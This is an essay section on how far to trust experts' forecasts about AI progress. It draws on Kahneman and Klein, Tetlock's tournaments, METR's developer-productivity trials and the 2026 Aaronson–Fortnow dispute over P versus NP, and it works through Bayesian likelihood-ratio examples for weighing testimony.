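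Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to reliability, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein advise looking instead at the environment and at the expert's opportunities to learn it.

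They drew on Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, who thought researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. His review sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed:

| Performed well | Performed badly | Did both, depending on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, and judges of livestock, soil and grain | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

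Software and computer engineers are in none of the columns. They probably belong in the third, which Kahneman and Klein think is the normal case. Auditors, for example, are good with figures such as unpaid bills but may be much worse at spotting fraud. The features that Shanteau found in the successful occupations suggest a similar division for engineers:

| Feature | Judging a present system | Forecasting its successors |
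|---|---|---|
| Does the thing stay the same? | Yes, while the engineer tests one version | No, because methods, data and budgets change |
| How often can one practise? | Many times a day | A few times in a career |
| How soon does feedback come? | Often within minutes | After years, and people dispute it |
| Is it about things or people? | Mostly a thing | Partly what investors and rival researchers will do |

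Practice at the first task makes the second riskier, because it gives engineers confidence based on their success with different questions. Kahneman and Klein describe the same problem among financial analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones.

Their conditions apply to intuition, so they can matter less when a forecaster calculates. Khatri and colleagues did not need decades of practice to extend a training curve. But many calculations rely partly on intuition. The lithography experts had a correct formula, but used their judgement to estimate how large a lens could practically be.

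Kahneman and Klein also say that engineers typically refuse to give opinions outside their competence. The engineers in the preceding sections often gave such opinions, but any who refused would have left no prediction to record.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of whether experts can forecast. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, including political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The project lasted almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that most questions offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes to show how likely they thought each one was.

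Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is higher when they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. On average they did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than formal statistical models. The experts averaged 12 years' experience, but those with more did no better than those with less. Experts were also no more accurate within their own specialities than outside them.

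Knowledge did help, since Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. But Gardner and Tetlock (2011) conclude in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that it adds little beyond about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

The better experts differed from the rest in how they thought. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything and were more willing to call things certain or impossible. The other group, the foxes, combined many ideas and often said "however". Foxes were more accurate, and they changed their minds more when events surprised them. Collins reports that foxes shifted their views 59 percent as far as their own earlier odds required, while hedgehogs shifted theirs 19 percent as far.

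The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked only hard questions with sensible options. Experts would easily have beaten chance if some options had been absurd, such as growth of a million percent. This is a fair objection to comparing the experts with chance, but it doesn't explain why they lost to a rule that predicted more of the same.

It is unclear how far the results apply to engineers, because computing has long, well-measured trends, such as the price of a calculation, and politics has few. Specialist knowledge has also helped somewhat with AI, as it did on the mathematics questions in the 2022 tournament. The finding about years of experience seems more likely to apply to engineers. It fits Wise's study of older predictions about technology and the surveys of AI researchers, in which career length made little difference to the dates people gave.

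According to Gardner and Tetlock, weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied, because they make explicit predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Even so, their forecasts beyond about a week are little better than a coin toss.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Practitioners can also misjudge a present system when part of the feedback is missing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed real jobs and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. The 246 jobs took about two hours each.

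| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39 percent less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38 percent less |
| Developers' forecast | 24 percent less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20 percent less |
| Measured result | 19 percent more |

The developers were good at predicting which jobs would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it, where 1 would be a perfect match. One would expect this from Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Developers constantly finish jobs and find out how long each took, but they never do the same job both with and without AI, so ordinary work gives them no feedback on the difference AI makes.

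Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

The result soon went out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant warned that citing it three months later would be a mistake. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Forty-seven new developers took 4 percent less time, with a margin of error from 15 percent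 less to 9 percent more.

These estimates of the speedup from AI are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR (2026) thinks developers were faster with AI by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

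Self-reports remain hard to interpret. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the trial, but METR admits that they may have overreacted to it or do different work.

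METR has since run a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld jobs by giving everyone the same job. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with having no AI.

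### Hinton and the radiologists

In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hinton had better grounds than almost anyone for expecting programs to improve at recognising images. His group had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and error rates had fallen steeply since. By 2020 some programs matched specialists at single tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms. But no program could read the full range of scans that a radiologist reads. Hinton's experience had also taught him little about the rest of the job, which includes deciding which scan a patient needs, discussing results with other doctors and carrying out procedures. Radiologists in a Vancouver study published in 2013 spent only about 36 percent of their time reading images.

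By the formula behind Fred Brooks's argument, software that read every scan would let the same radiologists do about 1.6 times as much work. If hospitals ordered 60 percent more scans, they would need as many radiologists as before.

Merel Huisman and colleagues surveyed 1,041 radiologists and trainees, mostly in Europe, and reported in 2021 that 38 percent feared AI would replace them, with the fear more common among those who knew little about AI. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford who also works on AI, predicted that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't, and many of his colleagues repeated the prediction. They had an interest in believing it, but they were right about the next decade. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

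Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That reasonably defends his view of the technology, but a student choosing a speciality in 2016 needed a forecast about the job. Experts in the task predicted the job's future better than Hinton, who had helped build the technology.

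### Coulom's ten years

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2014 it was the best-known board game at which computers still lost to leading players. Chess programs could estimate who was winning by counting pieces, but no one had found a comparable method for Go.

Rémi Coulom, a French programmer, had made the most important advance in 2006. His program, Crazy Stone, used a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which plays the game to its end many times with more or less random moves and counts the wins. If move A leads to a win in 73 percent of these games and move B in 54 percent, A is probably better. The program then spends more time exploring the promising moves.

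In March 2014 the Go program Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a leading professional, with a head start of four stones. When a reporter asked when a machine would win without a head start, the program's developer, Rémi Coulom, said, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like making predictions. Other builders gave no date. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) said that progress had slowed over the previous few years, but that programs would "eventually" match the best players if researchers kept refining them with a little more knowledge of the game.

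It took two years for a program to beat a top Go player. When Google announced AlphaGo in January 2016, it said other programs still played only as well as amateurs. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, and that March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It used Coulom's tree search but added neural networks trained to suggest moves and estimate who was winning.

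Coulom was right about how strong Go programs were, and probably about how slowly the existing method was improving. Like almost everyone, he had no experience of applying deep learning to Go. The evidence that it might work came from computer vision, where neural networks had been winning contests since 2012. His own career also gave him reason for caution, because Go programs had stopped improving in 2004 until his method led to further progress.

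In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, predicted that a computer would beat the best Go players in about ten years. His date was almost exactly right, but largely for the wrong reason, because he expected the win to come from the kind of massive search that Deep Blue used.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these three cases with the main ones from earlier sections. The fourth column gives the premise that each person's experience least supported.

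| Who and when | Role | What they saw correctly | Premise outside their experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Builders | Computers could in principle play chess and prove theorems | How much harder the next problems were | Too optimistic |
| AT&T engineers, early 1960s | Rival builders | Switching packets cost too much | Computing would stay expensive | Too pessimistic |
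| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Former builder | Translation needs knowledge of the world | People would have to supply it | Too pessimistic |
| Amdahl, 1967 | Rival builder | Serial work limits a fixed job | Users would not enlarge their jobs | Too pessimistic |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Rival builders | Single-layer networks have strict limits | More layers would not help | Too pessimistic |
| Pierce, 1969 | Engineer of related systems | Sound alone does not identify words | Only something like human intelligence could fill the gaps | Too pessimistic |
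| Lithography experts, late 1970s | Builders | The formula, and the equipment of the day | Lenses and coatings would improve little | Too pessimistic |
| Schank, 1984 | Builder | Companies were promising too much | When customers would lose patience | Held |
| Keyes, 1985 | Engineer of rival devices | New switches lacked gain and tolerance | Nobody would find a way round this | Held |
| Fred Brooks, 1986 | Task expert | Much of programming is deciding what to build | No tool would do that work within ten years | Held |
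| Wilks, 1994 | Rival builder | Tables of word sequences run out of data | Statistics would always need tables | Too pessimistic |
| Metcalfe, 1995 | Engineer of related systems | The internet was congested | Nobody would pay for enough capacity | Too pessimistic |
| Vision researchers, before 2012 | Rival builders | Small datasets favoured designed features | Data and computing would stay scarce | Too pessimistic |
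| Coulom, 2014 | Builder | Programs were about four stones too weak | No much better method was near | Too pessimistic |
| Hinton, 2016 | Builder of neural networks | Programs would read images much better | Reading images was most of the job | Too optimistic |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Engineer of related systems | Driverless cars would spread slowly | How well they would soon serve one city | Mostly held |
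| LeCun, 2022 | Rival builder | Text seldom states obvious physical facts | A model could not infer them | Too pessimistic |
| Marcus, 2022 | Rival builder | Models were unreliable | Larger networks and new training would not fix much | Too pessimistic |
| Tao, 2024 | Task expert | Published proofs leave out failed attempts | Models would learn mainly from publications | Too pessimistic |
| Karpathy, 2025 | Builder | Agents failed on unusual code | Useful coding agents were not months away | Too slow on coding, otherwise open |
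| METR's developers, 2025 | Task experts | Which jobs would take longest | How long they would have taken without AI | Too optimistic |

Practitioners may diagnose present obstacles well but misjudge how fast data, computing power and methods will change. These cases seem at first to support that hypothesis, since 11 of the 14 people or groups who were too pessimistic overlooked or underestimated such a change. The exceptions are Amdahl, who was mainly wrong about users; Metcalfe, who was wrong about investors; and LeCun, who was wrong about how much ordinary text could teach.

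But the count is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a correctly described obstacle later disappears, something must have changed, and in computing that is usually data, computing power or methods. Most of the cases are also famous, and anyone filling in the fourth column already knows what happened.

The first half of the hypothesis is easier to test, and it clearly fails in some cases. METR's developers misjudged tools they were using every day. The AI researchers in the 2022 survey gave future dates for things AI had already done, and Rodney Brooks overestimated how often Waymo's cars needed human help. Practitioners seem reliable about obstacles they have run into themselves, but less reliable about systems they know from reports or about comparisons they never get to make.

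Practitioners also err by expecting too much. Simon and Newell thought computers would advance far faster than they did. The machine learning experts who forecast METR's result overestimated how much existing tools would help, and by more than the developers did.

The people who judged change correctly had often worked with the technology that was changing. Keyes had spent years at IBM watching transistors improve while competing devices failed to catch up. Nikon and Canon knew how much better lenses could become, and the engineers at Bell Labs who liked Baran's network worked with digital circuits. When Krizhevsky's group predicted that faster chips and larger datasets would improve their results, they had just seen both help. A year of results was enough to improve Steinhardt's forecasts of benchmark scores.

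This kind of experience does not guarantee a correct forecast. Amdahl had ten years of figures showing that the share of housekeeping work hardly changed, but he was wrong because the figures came from programs not written for parallel machines. Coulom had ended one long stall in computer Go with a new method, but eight years later he did not expect another new method to arrive as soon as it did.

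## How much weight to give a practitioner's testimony about AI

When a practitioner predicts that AI will stop improving, the listener usually already has some idea of how likely that is. The prediction should change the listener's estimate only if the practitioner is more likely to make it when a stall is coming than when one isn't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### The calculation

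The odds of a stall are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds of a stall before hearing the testimony, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such testimony if a stall is coming, divided by its probability if no stall is coming.

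Suppose a programmer with thirty years' experience says language models will soon stop improving, where "soon" means within five years. Suppose also that the listener had put the chance of this at 40 percent beforehand, and that such a programmer would predict a stall 80 percent of the time if one were coming and 50 percent of the time if not. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured them.

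- Prior odds: 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67
- Likelihood ratio: 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6
- Posterior odds: 0.67 × 1.6 = 1.07
- Posterior probability: 1.07 ÷ 2.07 = 52 percent

Counting 100 imaginary cases gives the same answer:

| | Programmer predicts a stall | Programmer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Progress continues | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The programmer predicts a stall in 62 cases, and progress stalls in 32 of them, or 52 percent. The testimony changes the estimate only modestly because half of such programmers would predict a stall even if none were coming.

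A witness who rarely makes such claims and names a test in advance, as Malik did for neural networks, might predict a stall 60 percent of the time if one were coming and 10 percent of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is then 6, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, and the probability of a stall rises from 40 to 80 percent. This witness misses more real stalls than the programmer does but raises far fewer false alarms.

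The answer also depends on where the listener started:

| Probability before | After the programmer (ratio 1.6) | After the second witness (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15 percent | 40 percent |
| 40 percent | 52 percent | 80 percent |
| 70 percent | 79 percent | 93 percent |

Years of experience affect the ratio only if they help the speaker tell a coming stall from continued progress. Someone who has predicted a stall every year for a decade has a ratio close to 1, however long their career.

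The philosopher Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. If this were true in every field, the ratio would always be about 1 and listeners could ignore experts' forecasts. But experts do much better in regular environments with quick feedback, so it makes more sense to estimate the ratio separately for each kind of claim.

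### Why lists of failures cannot supply the ratio

A list of famous mistakes, like the one behind Clarke's law, covers only the 30 cases in which the programmer predicted a stall and progress continued. The likelihood ratio also depends on the other three numbers in the table of cases.

Even a complete count of predictions has to be compared with how often all comparable technologies stalled in the same period, whether or not anyone predicted it. Suppose 70 of 100 predicted stalls happened. If 70 percent of all comparable technologies stalled, the predictions provided no information and the likelihood ratio is 1. If only 40 percent stalled, the ratio is (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (40 ÷ 60), or 3.5.

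Nobody has collected these figures for AI, so a listener has to guess the ratio and should try several values. If the listener's initial estimate is 40 percent, a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged and a ratio of 3 raises it to 67 percent. A listener who would make the same decision at both ends of that range doesn't need a more exact ratio.

### Ten witnesses with one reason

Suppose nine more programmers agree with the first. Multiplying together ten factors of 1.6 gives about 110, which would raise the listener's 40 percent to 99 percent. That would be correct if each programmer's testimony were separate evidence. But if all ten had the same training and give the same reason, for example that good training text is running out, the listener has heard the same argument ten times.

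The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used likelihood ratios to show why. With two witnesses, the listener multiplies the first witness's ratio by this factor:

probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ probability that the second agrees with the first if it is false

A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even though the follower, who believes the same things as the guru, is exactly as reliable. A less devoted follower who agrees 80 percent of the time in either case also adds none.

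Most practitioners partly follow others and partly judge for themselves. If the testimony of each of the nine extra programmers multiplies the ratio by 1.1, the combined ratio is about 3.8 and the listener's estimate rises to 72 percent.

A second witness adds evidence only if they had some chance of noticing that the first was wrong. According to Goldman, this can happen if the second witness has separate evidence, such as a different experiment, or has looked hard for faults in the first one's reasons and found none. Two engineers who read the same essay therefore support each other much less than do an engineer who has seen larger training runs bring smaller gains and an investor who has seen funding dry up.

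The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows of no connection between experts may treat them as independent and count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, even if they have never influenced each other. That seems right for computing, where news and arguments spread quickly. In the AAAI survey, 76 percent of researchers, or about 361 people, doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among independent witnesses would be.

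### Goldman's evidence for choosing between experts

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree. This table applies them to predictions about AI, with questions and weaknesses.

| Evidence | Question about a predicted stall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Does the speaker answer the best points on the other side? | A skilled debater can look like an expert. |
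| Agreement from other experts | Do people with different evidence agree? | They may share a source. |
| Other experts' assessments, including qualifications | Do people who train models respect this person's judgement? | A qualification seldom tests forecasting. |
| Interests and biases | Does the speaker sell AI, or a skill that AI may replace? | Both sides often have something to gain. |
| Track record | Which of the speaker's earlier predictions came true? | Most practitioners have made few with dates. |

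Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for studies funded by drug companies. The companies may have tested more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole difference. Still, an unfavourable result from a company is more striking than a favourable one. For the same reason, a warning that AI progress is slowing deserves more attention when it comes from someone whose shares would fall in value if people believed it.

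Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can often check a prediction that only an expert could have made. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, gives an unusually frank example in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026). He scored his own forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems:

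| Forecast made in | Proof expected by | Gasarch's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2011 | Wrong |
| 2016 | 2026 | Right |
| 2026 | 2046 | Literally right, but really wrong |

In January 2026 he was thinking the proof would take 10 to 20 years, but it took about seven months. Someone who saw only the dates would score him two out of three, but his own account suggests that he could not judge the speed of AI-assisted mathematics even a few months ahead.

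Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that novices need expertise to apply Goldman's criteria properly. Levy accepts that the criteria are appropriate and that people use them, but argues that a well-prepared debater can defeat a real expert. Judging whether scientists are too dependent on one another also requires detailed knowledge of their field, since all scientists rely on colleagues. Levy concludes that the criteria mostly help people extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so they are little help to someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources.

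The objection is strong against counting experts or judging debates, but weaker against checking dated predictions with clear outcomes, because a layperson can see whether a promised product has arrived. Even then, someone has to decide which past predictions resemble the present one.

### Arguments a listener can check

A listener who can check an argument has less need to know who made it. If practitioners believe a claim only because of an argument the listener has fully checked, their belief gives the listener no further evidence. For example, anyone who follows the four conditions for exclusive-or can see that a single threshold unit cannot compute it, without relying on Minsky's reputation.

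There are good objections to relying too often on one's own assessment of an expert's argument. Experts are more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and a listener who checks only the evidence presented will not notice what is missing. People also often think they have understood a technical argument when they haven't. And some steps in an argument depend on judgement that takes years to acquire and that the speaker can't fully explain.

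In the failed predictions covered earlier, Amdahl's and LeCun's formulas were correct, but their assumptions were wrong. This suggests that a listener can use the argument to find the assumption that matters most, then ask who has direct experience with it. For LeCun's calculation about compounding errors, that means someone who has measured how often models fix their own errors.

### Extending a trend instead

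A listener can also do without witnesses and extend a measured trend. Both methods depend on assumptions:

| | Testimony | Extending a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The speaker can recognise signs of a coming change. | The causes of the trend will continue, and the measure still reflects what matters. |
| Fails when | The speaker's experience is of something else, or the speaker would have said the same anyway. | A resource runs out, the measure reaches its maximum or the pace changes. |
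| Works best when | The speaker knows something that the figures do not yet show. | The record is long and the extension is short. |

Small differences in the pace of progress lead to large differences over long periods. If the length of job that AI models can complete starts at two hours and keeps doubling as fast as it did in 2025, it will grow about 12,000-fold in five years, to about 12 working years. At the slower pace of 2024, it will grow about 940-fold, to about one working year. A forecast for the next six months depends much less on which pace is right.

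A trend can also reach a real limit without warning. The schoolbook method of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Since the late 1960s researchers have found methods with exponents below 3. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by Gasarch on Computational Complexity, reports that Google DeepMind reached 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the minimum for methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations, though someone extending the trend would have expected the exponent to keep falling.

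The experts did not foresee this either. Gasarch had thought, half-jokingly, that 35 days without improvement would be a sign that 2.25 was the limit, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that many well-qualified colleagues expressed extreme confidence that the true exponent was 2. They were wrong, and Aaronson had seen no strong argument for their view.

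The two methods work well together if the listener takes the prior odds from the trend and updates them by a likelihood ratio based on the testimony. A comment on *Evaluating expertise: a clear box model* lists predicting better than simple extrapolation as a sign of an expert, a standard that Tetlock's political experts failed to meet. The listener must also avoid counting evidence twice. If a programmer with thirty years' experience argues only that benchmark scores have levelled off, and the listener has already allowed for that, the testimony adds no new evidence.

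### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

In late 2026 two leading specialists disagreed publicly about how soon anyone will settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

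Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson put his confidence at 96 percent. They disagree about how near a proof is. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was "not far". Eight days later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow repeated his long-held belief: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

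They were looking at the same evidence. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof, found by AI, of a related claim called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, and the better-known determinant is ad − bc. For a matrix of 20 rows, both are sums of about 2.4 quintillion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes polynomial time. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

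Aaronson pointed out that specialists had considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, released a day later, surprised him even more, because he had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) why he thinks the gap is still wide. Calculations limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs, so a method for showing what the first can't do may not work for the second. For example, a computer can quickly test whether such a calculation always gives zero by trying random inputs, but the matching question about true-or-false circuits, even very simple ones, is as hard as any problem in NP.

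Other specialists have been cautious. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Varun Kanade of Oxford University thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it is an open question whether the new result has any bearing on P versus NP.

Fortnow's first premise is that nobody has a workable approach. His decades in the field make him a very good witness to that, and Aaronson does not name an approach either. Fortnow's second premise, which he stated in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), is that AI will not come up with the necessary techniques on its own. His experience of complexity theory supports this premise much less, because it is a forecast about AI.

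A reader called Patrick made a similar objection under Fortnow's December post. He argued that if AI can soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, then "not in my lifetime" amounts to saying that people would not find a proof in hundreds of years. Fortnow also argues that a proof must rule out infinitely many possible algorithms. Another reader answered that Alan Turing's proof about which programs eventually stop does that, and is short. A third replied that no algorithm can solve Turing's problem, however long it runs, and that this is much easier to prove than a claim about fast algorithms only.

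Fortnow's track record is mixed. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove several assumptions about how hard certain problems are. He was right for about ten years, until AI refuted one of them in 2026. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in and checking the proofs in his papers, and he now admits that he failed to imagine it would find proofs itself within five years. He did better in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), where he expected AI to be able to check well-written proofs in the "near future".

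His most relevant forecast is in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), from June, where he saw a "huge chasm" between the kind of problem AI had just solved and the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved one of the Millennium problems about three months later. Aaronson has less of a record on this subject, though he was right to doubt that the matrix multiplication exponent was 2. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), someone asked him at dinner on 19 November whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure of that, and read about the proof the next morning.

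The likelihood ratio depends on how surprising each statement is. Fortnow says his view has not wavered for years, so he would probably have repeated it in December whether or not a proof was near. Aaronson had never said such a thing before, so his statement is more informative, though he wrote it in great excitement. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a listener gives a proof within five years a 30 percent chance. If Aaronson's statement is twice as likely when a proof is near as when it is not, the estimate rises to 46 percent. If Fortnow's statement is 90 percent likely when a proof is near and 95 percent likely when it is not, the estimate then falls only to 45 percent.

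Fortnow's reasons may still be good, but they are old and public, so they should already have lowered the listener's starting estimate. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are public too, and a listener who has already raised the estimate because of them should give less weight to Aaronson's reaction to them.

Nobody can measure how much of a proof is complete, so there is no useful trend to extend. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which AI agents proved 457 small results related to P versus NP in about twenty hours. Maier explains that this doesn't show that an answer is any closer.

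Fortnow has, however, named easier tests. In June he suggested that people using AI on P versus NP should first prove that satisfiability, a standard NP problem, has no algorithm whose running time grows no faster than the square of the problem's size. He called this "galactically simpler" than proving P ≠ NP, but predicted that they would fail at it too. If AI proves it, an outsider will have good reason to move towards Aaronson's view.

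For now, a listener should believe Fortnow that no known method is close to working, but give little weight to "in my lifetime". Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck saying of another November result that he had never thought he would see anything like it in his lifetime. Aaronson's "not far" is also hard to use, because he gives no date. The day before, he had written that he had no idea whether a proof would take a day or a year. Both men would be wrong if the proof arrived in fifteen years and Fortnow was still alive.

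### Questions to ask, and how to act while unsure

These questions apply to any claim that AI, or another technology, is about to reach a limit:

- What exactly will stop improving, and by when?
- What result would change the speaker's mind?
- Would this person have said the same thing if no limit were near?
- Which assumption matters most, and does the speaker have direct experience of it?
- Have others reached the same conclusion from different evidence?
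- What does the measured trend suggest, and does the speaker know something the figures don't show?
- What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim?

The answers help a listener estimate the chance of a stall, but the right decision also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a company can prepare for much better AI for $1 million, and will lose $10 million if that AI arrives and it has not prepared. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance of much better AI is above 10 percent, which means the chance of a stall is below 90 percent. The thirty-year programmer's testimony raised the estimated chance of a stall to 52 percent and the more careful witness's raised it to 80 percent, so neither should change the company's decision.

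Whether to prepare for a change in AI also depends on what a person would have to give up. A student who would have to leave a paid apprenticeship might reasonably wait, even if AI progress is unlikely to stall. Steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as trying each new model on the same set of tasks, make sense across a wide range of probabilities.

The same reasoning applies to encryption, much of which relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Even if P and NP differ, AI could find shortcuts for those particular problems. Basu and Sabin report that many organisations don't know which encryption methods they use, and that replacing them can mean replacing equipment. An organisation can therefore start listing its encryption methods now, without deciding whether Aaronson or Fortnow is right.
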